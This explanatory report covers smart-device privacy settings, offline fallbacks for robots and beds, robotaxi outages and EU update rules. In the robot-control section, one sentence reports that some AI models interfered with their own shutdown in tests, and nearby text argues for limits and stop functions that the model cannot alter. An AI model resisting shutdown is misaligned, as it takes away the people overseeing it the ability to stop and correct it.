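Refusing had the most severe consequences on Vizio's television. Owners who declined to share "Activity Data" during set-up could use only the HDMI and coaxial inputs, without any apps. Those who agreed and later changed their minds had to reset the whole television. Few people who bought the set for its apps would accept losing them, so the choice is much less free than it looks.

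The Sony and TCL models offered a "basic TV" mode that needed no Google account but lacked the advertised smart features. Hisense's U8QG, which runs the same Google software, required a Google account during set-up. Consumer Reports similarly found that buyers can't refuse Google's policies if they want the smart functions. Google told Consumer Reports that its platform does not use automatic content recognition (ACR), though individual brands may.

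Other makers made the choice hard to recognise. On the Roku Pro Series, the testers first found ACR mentioned in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the voice remote. They could continue past that screen only by selecting "I understand". Hisense's 32A4NV presented recognition as a picture mode, so an owner could turn it on to get a better picture without learning whether the maker also used the data for advertising.

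After Texas sued several TV makers, Samsung agreed to stop collecting ACR data from Texans without consent. LG must show a pop-up disclosure and provide a simple way to opt out, according to National Law Review. These settlements should make the off setting easier to find, but they don't help owners check that it works.

### What a traffic test can miss

Most television traffic is encrypted, so a tester can see which server a television contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but not what the data contains. The RTINGS testers had to infer the traffic's purpose from the server's name and the timing. If Samsung had sent its fingerprints to a server with an ordinary name, the same test might not have identified them.

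This makes a broken setting easier to prove than a working one. In 2013, after an owner discovered that his LG television was gathering information without permission, LG admitted that its opt-out had not worked as promised (Robertson, 2013, *LG admits its Smart TVs were ignoring privacy settings*). A stop in traffic after an opt-out is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one identifiable stream has stopped. On the Samsung television, the Netflix app kept sending logs to Netflix's servers after the testers had turned ACR off. That is normal for a streaming app, but an owner might reasonably have thought that the setting covered it.

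Makers could fix part of this problem cheaply by sending viewing data to a separate, publicly named server. Anyone with a suitable router could then check whether the traffic stopped when they chose the off setting, and could block it without also blocking software updates. A dishonest maker could still send the data to another server, so owners would still have to trust the maker, though less than before.

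A product can also store data and send it later. In September 2026 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus published an investigation of LG televisions, carried out with Level1Techs and independent security researchers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Your LG smart TV can listen even when the screen is off* (2026), the investigators found flaws that could let an attacker record sound through a television's microphone while the television appeared to be off. They also captured sound while the television was offline, and it could keep the recording until the connection returned.

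Storage would hardly limit such an attack. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second takes up 7.2 megabytes an hour, so one gigabyte holds about 139 hours. If software on the television first turned the speech into text, an hour of steady talk, roughly 9,000 words, would take up about 54 kilobytes. A tester who stopped monitoring before the television reconnected would miss the transfer, and 54 kilobytes would be easy to overlook even if the tester kept monitoring.

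LG denies that its televisions record in standby but confirms that they scan the home network for other devices, which it calls standard across the industry, according to The Next Web's *LG denies the standby recording*. In Notebookcheck's *LG denies misusing 216,000,000 smart TVs for user surveillance*, LG says that a television records only when someone presses the voice button, or says "Hi LG" after turning on hands-free listening. LG also says that the television recognises this phrase without sending sound to a server. *Your LG TV Could Let Attackers Spy On You* (deCourville, 2026) reports that the researchers stand by their findings.

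Both sides could be right about the microphone, because LG describes how a television behaves when its software works as intended, while the demonstration involved a television under an attacker's control. A software-only setting protects an owner from a company that honours it, but not from someone who has taken over the software.

### Mute buttons, power switches and camera shutters

A software mute leaves the microphone powered and relies on the software to ignore its input. An attacker could bypass the mute, and the maker could change it in an update or remove a privacy option, as Amazon did with Alexa's option to process speech locally.

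A switch that physically cuts the microphone's power is much stronger, because no software can record from a microphone without electricity. The switch has to break the circuit itself, because if it only signals a chip to cut the power, the protection again depends on whatever controls that chip. It also cuts off only the microphones on its circuit, and a television may have another one in its remote control.

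Owners have trouble telling a hardware mute from a software mute. Saying the wake word is a poor test, since a speaker with either kind will stay silent. A red light is little better if software controls it. An engineer can check a hardware mute by opening one unit and tracing the wires, and the result should hold for every unit with the same circuit, even after updates. An inspection of a software mute is reliable only until the next update.

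A camera shutter is the easiest to check, because the owner can see whether it covers the lens. While it is closed, nobody can see through the camera remotely, even if they control its software. The shutter doesn't block sound, though, and the camera behind it may still be running. The owner also has to remember to close it. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, note that most people who cover their webcams by hand report forgetting to cover them again.

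The same paper describes a prototype cover that closes by itself. A film over the lens turns opaque when the webcam's indicator light goes out, and clears only when the user presses a button. Attackers have been able to switch off indicator lights to hide a recording, but with this cover, doing so would also block the camera's view. In an experiment with 20 people who already used webcam covers, participants trusted the prototype more than a manual cover.

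Microphones are harder to block than cameras because sound passes around and through many barriers. This may be one reason people distrust mute buttons. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) points out that anyone who presses mute has to trust the maker's implementation. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), users rarely pressed the button and found such controls cumbersome. According to the University of Michigan's *Hey, Alexa, stop listening to everything I say*, several tried saying "Alexa, stop listening" instead, which speakers did not support at the time. Interviews in Saudi homes for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) found that some people relied on the mute button and others unplugged the device.

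*Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes Candid Mic, a microphone that runs on light and sits in a hinged case. Closing the case separates an exposed electrical connection at the hinge, so the user can see that the microphone has no power. Sixteen people who worried about secret recording trusted it more than an ordinary smart speaker.

The experiment used a small group of people chosen for their concerns, and it measured what they believed, so a case with a fake gap in the wire might have persuaded them just as well. People can also distrust a mute button that does prevent recording. A maker therefore needs a switch that breaks the circuit and a way for owners to see that the circuit is broken.

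### Disconnecting the product

Unplugging a smart speaker that has no battery stops it from listening and sending, and anyone can check that it is unplugged. This also stops any music or timers, and the speaker has to restart when it is plugged back in. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* proposes connecting the speaker through a remotely controlled smart plug, so the user doesn't have to go to the socket, but this adds another networked device to the house.

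After set-up, every television in the RTINGS tests worked offline as a display for HDMI devices. The Roku television had no simple menu setting for disconnecting from the network, so the testers had to unplug its network cable or remove it from the wireless network. An owner could remove it by changing the Wi-Fi password, but would then have to reconnect every other Wi-Fi device in the house.

Going offline for an evening protects much less than staying offline, because the television could send stored data when it reconnects. Owners who disconnect for good also stop receiving security updates. That seems reasonable for a television used only as a screen, since an attacker can't reach it over the internet. Disconnecting makes less sense for a product the owner reconnects every weekend, because it would then be online with old software.

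Many people who take a television offline plug in a streaming device instead. They have to trust that device's maker, which may learn what they watch across several apps. Apple's device was the best of the four in this respect. The testers found no mention of ACR during set-up, and apps on it must ask permission before tracking people across other companies' services. The television's maker no longer receives anything about the console or laptop.

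### Blocking only some of the traffic

A router can also block individual servers and leave the rest of the connection working. *Towards Automatic Identification and Blocking of Non-Critical IoT Traffic Destinations* (2020) argued that if a device still works after someone blocks a server, it probably didn't need to send that server anything. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues tested this on 31 household devices in *Blocking without Breaking* (2021).

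For their main results, the researchers tested one typical function of each device, such as a smart speaker answering "What is the capital of Italy?" They blocked one server, restarted the device, waited two minutes and triggered the function automatically. They made at least ten attempts and accepted a result only if at least 80 percent of them agreed. Even if each automatic check had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, eight or more out of ten would be wrong in only about one experiment in 13,000. If the function still worked, they kept that server blocked while they tested the next one.

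| Device | Function tested | Servers needed | Servers not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fire TV | Playing YouTube | 3 | 11 |
| Roku TV | Playing YouTube | 2 | 8 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | Answering a question | 3 | 7 |
| Google Home | Answering a question | 4 | 5 |
| TP-Link smart plug | Switching on and off | 1 | 3 |
| 15 devices with nothing to block | Various | 22 | 0 |

Across all 31 devices, the functions still worked without 62 of the 119 servers, including all those belonging to advertisers or other third parties. In the researchers' comparison, the unnecessary servers received only 1,931 bytes in total. But a message of a few bytes can reveal that someone is at home or has just turned on a light.

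The experiment probably makes blocking look safer than it is. The only server Samsung's smart-home hub could work without has "fw-update" in its name, which suggests it delivers new firmware. If that server were blocked, lamps would still switch on, but the hub might never receive another security fix. When the researchers compared several functions, about 90 percent of the devices tended to need the same servers for each. But they tested only some of each device's functions and did not consider functions that worked only partly, so a household could still lose something they did not test.

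The experiment may also overstate how many servers some devices need. The researchers controlled most of the devices with a phone outside the home network, which forced each command through the internet. A lamp that needed a server in this test might not need one to respond to a phone in the same room.

One list of blocked servers would not suit every product, because blocking all 62 servers for every device would have broken three devices. Amazon's speakers need a particular server to process voice commands, but a Fire TV plays YouTube without it. The owner of a Fire TV could probably switch off the voice assistant by blocking that server at the router, without relying on any setting in the television. Blocking would fail on a product like the TCL television if its viewing data goes to servers that it also needs for other functions. It also would not help with the 15 devices that needed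 every server they contacted, because their owners could stop the sending only by giving up the function.

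## What must keep working when the network or the remote model is gone?

Some household devices cannot do even one ordinary task unless every server they contact is working, so they fail whenever the maker's servers fail. A speaker goes quiet, but a heated bed may stay hot, and a robot may be carrying a pan of soup when its instructions stop arriving. Safety functions must keep working inside the product without a connection, and in many products the ordinary controls should too.

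### One command, from the server to the motor

When an owner asks a home robot with a remote model to put a pan on the table, the command passes through five stages and can be late, lost or wrong at each one.

| Stage | Late | Lost | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sends speech and a camera picture to the server | The picture shows the room as it was | The model has nothing to work from | A dirty lens hides a glass on the table |
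| The remote model works out the next step | Too many robots are using the same servers | The server crashes | The model chooses an unsafe place for the pan |
| The network carries the step back | Someone has moved in the meantime | The step never arrives | Steps arrive twice or in the wrong order |
| The local controller calculates the joint movements | An overloaded computer misses its deadline | The controller crashes | A faulty sensor reports a false position |
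| The motors move the arm | A heavy load slows the arm | A wire breaks | The joint moves too far |

If the picture takes 0.1 seconds to reach the server, the model takes 0.6 seconds to process it and the reply takes another 0.1 seconds, the robot acts on a view of the room that is 0.8 seconds old. Although the model's step was right for the room in the picture, a toddler walking at 1 metre per second has moved 0.8 metres by then, perhaps into the path of the arm.

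A late command can be more dangerous than a lost one, because a robot can stop when it receives nothing but may carry out an old command. The usual remedy is to timestamp each command and have the robot discard any that are too old.

If a server tells a robot to roll forward 20 centimetres, gets no confirmation and sends the command again, the robot may roll 40. Numbering the commands lets the robot ignore the duplicate. The server could also send a destination instead of a distance, so that a robot already there won't move when the command arrives again.

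### The model proposes and the local controller sets the limits

Engineers usually let the remote model propose actions, while a small controller in the robot enforces limits and can stop the robot on its own. The limits might cover speed, force, where the robot may go and how close it may come to a person. If the model proposes swinging the arm at 1.5 metres per second near a person, and the limit there is 0.25, the arm moves at 0.25. The controller needs no connection to do this, and the model must have no way to change the limits.

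This arrangement works well for dangers that an engineer can express as a number. It doesn't help much when the robot moves safely but does something unsafe, such as putting a plastic bowl on a hot hob, which breaks no limit on speed or force. The maker could add a local rule that keeps the arm away from the hob altogether, but that would also prevent the robot from cooking.

A robot with a language model on board, like NEO, doesn't need the network to run the model, so it might go on doing simple chores when the broadband fails. The model can still be wrong, so the robot also needs separate limits. These should run on a separate processor, because a model that used up a shared computer's memory could freeze the controller too. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, which is another reason to keep the stop function outside the model.

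A maker could also use two models. A large one on a server would plan the difficult chores. When the connection drops, a smaller one on the robot would only need to safely put down whatever the robot is holding and move it out of the way. That is much easier than clearing a table, and the maker can test it more thoroughly.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation supports this division, though it doesn't mention remote models. Under the regulation, neither errors in a machine's control logic nor a connection to a remote device that communicates with the machine may lead to hazardous situations. A server that runs an AI model seems to be such a device. If so, a maker couldn't excuse an injury by saying that the bad command came from the server.

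### Heartbeats

When a robot receives nothing, it can't detect whether the connection has failed or the sender has nothing to send. As with wireless stop controls, the remedy is a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If several heartbeats in a row are missing, the robot treats the connection as lost.

For example, a remote operator might be steering a wheeled robot at 0.5 metres per second. The robot is meant to receive a heartbeat signal every 100 milliseconds and brakes after three missed signals. It travels 0.15 metres in those 300 milliseconds. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 0.125 metres, by the same formula as for an emergency stop, so the robot stops after 0.275 metres.

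The maker could shorten that distance by having the product brake after a single missed heartbeat, but wireless networks routinely lose messages. The table assumes that the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred at random.

| Missed signals before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.175 m | 10 seconds |
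| 2 | 0.10 m | 0.225 m | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 0.15 m | 0.275 m | 28 hours |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.375 m | 32 years |

If losses are random, each extra missed heartbeat the robot waits for adds 5 centimetres to its stopping distance and makes false stops about a hundred times rarer. This calculation is far too optimistic because real losses tend to come in bursts. If a microwave oven interrupts the Wi-Fi for 0.4 seconds twice an hour, the robot misses about four heartbeats each time. A limit of three then produces two false stops an hour, and a limit of five produces none. A maker therefore has to measure losses in real homes before choosing the limit.

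False stops are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. A robot that halts twice an hour in a doorway will trip someone eventually, and its owner will look for a way to turn the check off. Late stops matter more as speed rises. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels 0.6 metres during three missed signals, before its brakes start.

A staged response avoids some of this trade-off. The robot could start braking at the second missed signal, speed up again if the heartbeat returns, and require a deliberate restart only after the fifth miss. It would still stop within 0.225 metres. If signals were lost at random, it would slow briefly about every 17 minutes, which a person in the room might barely notice.

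The heartbeat should come from the same process that produces the commands, so that one cannot fail without the other. If a separate program on the server sends it, the signal continues after the AI model has frozen. The local controller and the motors also need a heartbeat between them, so that the motors don't keep carrying out the last command after the controller has crashed.

The more a product can do locally, the longer it can safely wait before responding to a lost connection, so not every product needs to react within half a second. A human operator or model that steers a robot from moment to moment has to stay connected. But if a remote model sends a new step only every ten seconds, and the robot can carry out each step safely by itself, the robot can finish its current step before responding to a lost connection.

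### The right response depends on the product

Halting at once is the obvious response to a lost connection, and for some products it is a poor one.

| Product | Sensible response | Danger of simply switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Finish the run, or halt | Little, though it may block a doorway |
| Washing machine | Finish the cycle | Hot water and wet clothes stay in the drum |
| Robot arm with a load | Hold the load, then lower it | The load falls |
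| House heating | Keep heating within limits | Pipes may freeze |
| Heated bed | Return to a mild temperature and accept manual control | The sleeper gets cold |
| Humanoid with a remote operator | Stop the task, then crouch | The robot falls over |
| Driverless car | Pull over somewhere safe | It blocks traffic or gets hit from behind |

China's framework for humanoids gives similar examples, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering the arms.

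One Siemens thermostat follows its owner's schedule while it can reach the cloud, and without a network it always runs in "Comfort" mode. This is safe in winter because the house stays warm without anyone having to do anything. But during a long outage the thermostat could heat an empty house for two weeks, which is why "within limits" matters. Storing the schedule on the thermostat would solve this. Four temperature changes a day make 28 entries a week, which fit in a kilobyte of memory, though the thermostat would also need a clock that keeps time without the network.

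Some responses to a lost connection work only for a limited time. A robot arm can hold a pan during a two-second interruption, but its motors heat up and its battery drains, so it should put the pan down after perhaps half a minute. A sensible maker would set several time limits and test what the robot does at each one.

When the connection returns, a robot that stopped halfway to a table should discard its old commands and look at the room again, because someone may have moved the table or be standing where it was. If the task was at all dangerous, the robot should also wait for a new order.

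### The beds that overheated

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools each side of a bed. The most expensive version includes a motorised base. At about 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 October 2025, a group of Amazon data centres in the eastern United States failed, and owners lost control of their beds. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* describes heat that stayed on full, bases stuck in a sitting position and one woman who had to unplug her bed.

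According to TweakTown's *No offline mode?*, smart beds stayed at their last setting during the AWS crash because the app needed the cloud for every adjustment. One owner couldn't log in to change an alarm. Another, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), wrote that a girlfriend's side of the bed "set itself to 110 f" (43 degrees Celsius) and wouldn't turn down. This conflicts with the account that beds kept their last setting, unless a scheduled change had already started. These are posts by individual owners, so they don't show how many beds overheated.

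Amazon said it had restored normal operations by about 6 a.m., according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database. Three hours of excess heat is unpleasant for a healthy adult, who can get out of bed, but it could injure someone who can't or who has little feeling in their legs. A limit stored in the bed itself could have prevented the prolonged heat, for example by allowing the highest temperatures for only half an hour without a connection and then returning to a mild one.

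Matteo Franceschetti, the chief executive, apologised that day and promised to work around the clock on an outage mode. The company announced it two days later. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that in "Backup Mode" the phone app controls the bed directly over Bluetooth. Owners can turn the Pod on and off, change the temperature, lower the base and silence an alarm. They can't save new alarms, and the bed no longer warms up automatically at bedtime. Autopilot, which adjusts the bed during the night, also stops because it depends on sleep data that the company's servers process. The Pod stores the night's data and sends it when the service returns.

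Two days is fast, which suggests the beds already had most of the hardware they needed. The list of functions is sensible too, because the automatic ones are dropped and those an uncomfortable person wants immediately are kept. Backup Mode starts automatically five minutes after a bed loses its Wi-Fi. But if the cloud fails, as it did in October, Eight Sleep's staff have to detect the outage and switch the mode on for the affected beds.

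A bed that detected missing heartbeats from the server could switch in both cases without anyone at the company having to act. The difference also makes the mode harder for owners to check, because turning off the router tests only a Wi-Fi failure, not a cloud failure. Owners can put the base in any position during a Wi-Fi outage but can only lay it flat during a cloud outage.

Competitors had already shown that a bed doesn't need the cloud for basic adjustments. Sleep Number lets people adjust its smart beds over Bluetooth from within 8 feet, without signing in to an account. The control unit in Sleepme's *OOLER Sleep System & Bluetooth* has a power button and two temperature buttons, so its owner doesn't need a phone. Buttons are the better backup at night, when a phone may be out of battery or in another room. Local controls would also keep a bed usable if its maker permanently ended the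 service.

### What the rules require

Section 1.2.6 of Annex III of the Machinery Regulation deals directly with lost connections. If the power supply or the network connection fails, fluctuates or comes back, this "shall not lead to hazardous situations". The maker must pay particular attention to six points:

- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- Its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way that could be dangerous.
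- If someone has already given a stop command, the machine must still stop.
- No moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, may fall or fly out.
- Nothing may get in the way of stopping the moving parts, automatically or by hand.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.

Section 1.2.1 also requires that a failed or faulty connection in wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation. "Faulty" seems to cover a connection that still works but delivers commands late or twice.

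The fourth point rules out a robot that drops its pan when the Wi-Fi fails. Legged robots would find it harder to comply, because section 1.2.6 also covers sudden battery failure. Their makers would have to fit a reserve battery that lasts long enough for the robot to crouch. A few seconds of power seems achievable, so the allowance for the state of the art would be a weak excuse for leaving the reserve battery out.

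These requirements cover danger but don't require a product to stay useful. A robot that sits down and does nothing until the server is back complies fully. A bed that stays stuck upright all night might also comply if nobody gets hurt. The requirements don't apply to cars, and probably don't apply to robot vacuums with Wi-Fi.

The European standards body ETSI has a weaker provision on keeping devices useful during an outage. Its standard EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), applies to household products that connect to a network. The outage clause in the parallel technical specification, TS 103 645, advises makers to design for failures of both data networks and power. Under that clause, devices "should remain operating and locally functional" without a network and recover cleanly when power returns.

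In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. All three provisions on outages use "should", so a product can conform to the standard and still stop working during an internet outage. The maker's only firm duty is to record a justification for each recommendation it doesn't follow. It may publish that record or keep it in its own files, where a buyer can't use it to check whether a bed works offline.

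"Locally functional" is also vague. A bed that stays at its last temperature is arguably still operating, although the person in it can't change anything. ETSI's definition of an "isolable" device is clearer, because the product must keep its main function when someone takes it off the network. For example, a smart fridge might lose its touchscreen but keep the food cold. ETSI recommends isolability only for devices whose software can't be updated, but it would be a good test for all devices, and shops could easily print it on the box.

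Clean recovery, which ETSI explains as normally resuming in the same state or a better one, can conflict with machinery law. Resuming is right for a fridge, but a robot arm that resumed its last movement when the power came back could hit someone who had leaned in to see what was wrong. The Machinery Regulation forbids such an unexpected start. ETSI acknowledges that safety regulations can also apply, so a maker of moving products should follow the stricter rule.

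The third provision concerns many devices reconnecting at once. If 100,000 beds reconnect in the same second after an outage, they may overload the servers and cause another outage. ETSI suggests that each device wait a random time before reconnecting. If the beds reconnected over ten minutes, they would average about 167 connections a second.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Too many simultaneous requests for remote help can also delay cars that drive without help most of the time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but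 so many asked for confirmation that the replies fell behind.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they answer 40 a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten each minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will get its answer five minutes later, which is little help if it is in the middle of a junction. These figures are invented, but any fixed number of staff has such a limit.

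In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, so fewer than 64 required someone to fetch the car. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

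The requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the company should have suspended it as soon as its cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" and didn't think the software in the cars had failed. That is a fair criticism of the delay, but the cars were designed to wait at a junction for an answer.

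City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a filing, San Francisco counted three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. The hotline was a poor backup for the remote employees, the other way of getting a car moved, because both ran out of capacity on the same evening.

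Some stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law. Staff who help one car at a time may release a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for their response.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests, so that it can react sooner, and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The marking moves decisions from the remote staff to the car, which is reasonable if the staff had rarely overruled the cars. Waymo notes that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it got. The marking also has to reach the cars, though, and the power cut knocked out mobile networks. The car therefore needs a local rule for dark traffic signals that works without a message from the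 company. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped cars could be in the way after an earthquake or a fire.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

The failure in Wuhan was more abrupt. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries. Reuters also reported that passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out.

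Their hesitation makes sense because some of the cars had stopped on fast roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated road and whose trip took nearly two hours. The car displayed a message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

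The police cited only a system failure, and the investigation was still under way when these reports appeared. Industry analysts thought that a fault in cloud communication or in the software might have triggered a "safe stop", and that the mechanism may not have accounted for how a mass failure would affect traffic, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). If a cloud fault was the cause, the cars stopped as their designers intended, but the designers had chosen the wrong safe state for an elevated road.

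A car that loses its connection should be able to drive to the next exit or lay-by with its own sensors and a stored map. At 60 kilometres per hour, it would reach an exit 2 kilometres away in two minutes. It should stop in the lane only as a last resort, when its sensors or driving computer have failed too. A fleet also shouldn't depend on one server whose failure affects every car. If 1,000 cars each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given evening, one would stop on average, with little effect on the city's traffic. If a hundred stopped at once, the failures would probably have a shared cause.

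China responded to the Baidu outage by suspending new licences for cars that drive without human help within set areas and telling local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. Those reviews could usefully include a test that cuts the connection to a whole test fleet at once, in ordinary traffic, and counts how many cars reach a place where they can safely stay.

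## What may the maker change by update or remote command after the sale?

Unlike an outage, a change that the maker makes on purpose can be permanent. The maker can send new software, send a command to a single product, or change the servers it relies on. From December 2027, EU law will let owners turn off automatic security updates and will require makers to deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Owners have much less protection against changes on the maker's servers.

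### How remote changes undo an owner's choice

A maker can undo an owner's choice by switching a function back on, removing a local option, moving a function to a server, disabling the product or ending the service. Amazon did several of these at once with some Echo speakers. Until 28 March 2025, their owners could select "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", and the speaker then processed their speech itself. ChannelNews' *Amazon Discontinues Local Voice Processing for Echo Devices* reports that Amazon withdrew the option and automatically switched owners who had selected it to "Don't Save Recordings". Their speakers then began sending Amazon the recordings they had chosen not to send, although Amazon deletes these after processing.

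Amazon explained that its new generative AI features rely on its cloud, and that it was focusing on the privacy controls customers use most. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* also describes the option as little used. This is partly because it was available on only three Echo models, in the United States, with the language set to English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

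The technical reason is better, but it applies only to the new features. The speakers already processed ordinary requests locally, so Amazon could have kept that option for people who didn't want the new features. Users who chose not to save recordings also lost Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025).

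In a more disputed case of remote disabling, an iLife A11 robot vacuum stopped working after a programmer named Harishankar blocked it from sending data to its maker. Technicians at a service centre reset its firmware and it ran normally on their open network, but it failed again on the home network where the block was in place. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to nuke smart vacuum* reports that Harishankar concluded "someone—or something" had remotely issued a kill command. According to 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him*, either the company disabled the vacuum by hand or an automated script did.

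The evidence for a deliberate command is one owner's analysis of one machine. The symptoms would also fit a vacuum that shuts itself down whenever it can't send data to its maker. In either case, the owner lost a working vacuum by refusing to share data, which is a risk for anyone who blocks servers at the router. A test that lasts a few minutes, like those by Mandalari and colleagues, would miss a shutdown that comes days later. Harishankar warns that several other brands use the same hardware, but this doesn't show that their makers would disable a product for the same reason.

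Sometimes the maker has little choice. Embodied, which made the children's AI robot Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round. Its *Closing FAQs* told owners that the robots would probably stop working within days. Parents lost several hundred dollars and had to explain to their children why a companion was "essentially, dying", as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) put it.

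Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot from its own home without the company's cloud. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners it was critical to install the latest update first, because the servers would close by 30 January. A family that had refused every update, to keep the robot unchanged, could have lost the use of it permanently. OpenMoxie also depended on staff at a failing company finding time to write it.

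### Automatic updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including smart speakers, televisions and connected robots. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. A product that reaches the market before then comes under the main rules only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Since 11 September 2026, however, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, even in these older products.

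The Act's requirements for updates give the owner several choices:

- Where automatic security updates suit the product, they are on by default, and the owner can turn them off through a clear and easy mechanism. The instructions must explain how.
- The product tells the owner about available updates and lets the owner postpone them temporarily.
- Security updates are free for consumers.
- Where technically feasible, the maker provides security updates separately from feature updates.

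A recital adds that makers should let users approve the download and installation as a final step. That would suit a home robot, because its owner could choose a time when nobody needs it and it isn't carrying anything.

The Act lets owners opt out of automatic security updates, which most owners should install, but gives them no equivalent right to refuse feature updates. It aims to ensure that nobody has to accept new features to get security fixes. However, a maker could send the two separately and still install both automatically, so the separation would do little for an owner who objected to Copilot being added to their television.

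Another requirement could help more, if authorities read it broadly. Products must protect their programs and configuration against any modification "not authorised by the user". This wording isn't limited to attackers, whom lawmakers presumably had in mind, so it might also cover a maker that switches on a setting the owner had refused. The maker would probably answer that the owner authorised all updates by accepting the terms of use at purchase. A court would then have to decide whether that general agreement outweighs the owner's later, specific choice.

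The EU's Digital Content Directive restricts changes to a service only when people buy that service separately, so it may not protect someone whose speaker came with its assistant.

### The cost of refusing updates

An owner who refuses all updates keeps the product's familiar functions but also its security flaws. These flaws can become more dangerous once a fix exists, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to publish information about a flaw after releasing the update that fixes it. Publication lets owners know what to do, but attackers can read the same information and look for products without the update. In justified cases, the maker may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix, but the delay doesn't protect people who never install it.

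Refusing updates may also put other people at risk. Consumer Reports and its partner organisations use the term "zombie devices" for products that no longer receive updates and that attackers can take over. If 3 percent of owners opted out on a model with 100,000 robots in use, 3,000 robots would keep a publicly known flaw, and an attacker could search for them automatically. A hijacked speaker mainly threatens privacy, but someone who took over a robot with arms could hurt a visitor who had no say in the settings.

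Installing every update immediately is also risky, because a faulty update can reach every product on the same night. Makers can reduce this risk by sending an update to 1 percent of products first and waiting a few days for problems to appear. Cautious owners can get the same benefit by postponing updates. The Act doesn't specify how long an owner may postpone. A week or two seems reasonable for most fixes, and a day or two if attackers are already using the flaw.

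Remote changes can also protect people from the product. If a maker discovers that a robot's arm sometimes closes on people's hands, it can disable the arm in thousands of homes within hours, whereas a recall letter might go unread for weeks. A ban on remote disabling would be a mistake. The maker should wait until the robot has put down anything it is holding, disable only the dangerous function, and tell the owner why. The vacuum's maker took none of these steps, and no danger to anyone seems to have justified the shutdown.

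### Can makers separate security fixes from new features?

Releasing security fixes separately from other updates would resolve much of this conflict, because owners could accept the fixes and refuse the rest. The main difficulty is testing, because every fix has to work with every combination of features that owners have accepted or refused. As with off switches for AI features, a maker can reduce the testing by limiting the options. It could offer only a current version and a stable one that gets security fixes but no new features. A large company can manage two versions, but supporting both may be a serious burden for a start-up.

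Under an exception in the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that has substantially modified a software product may provide security fixes only for the latest version, as long as users can move to it free of charge and without new hardware or other costs. Someone who stayed on the older version to avoid a new assistant could lose those fixes. The exception spares makers from maintaining old software indefinitely, but it may apply to the updates that change the product most.

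The two kinds of update can also be hard to tell apart. A recital accepts that a security update may modify a product's functions if the sole purpose is to reduce the risk. For example, a maker might close an insecure local connection and leave the owner with control only through the cloud. That could be a genuine fix, but a maker that wanted to move customers to its cloud anyway could describe the change in the same words. The Act requires makers to send an explanatory message with each security update. The message would be more useful if it also had to list every function the update removes.

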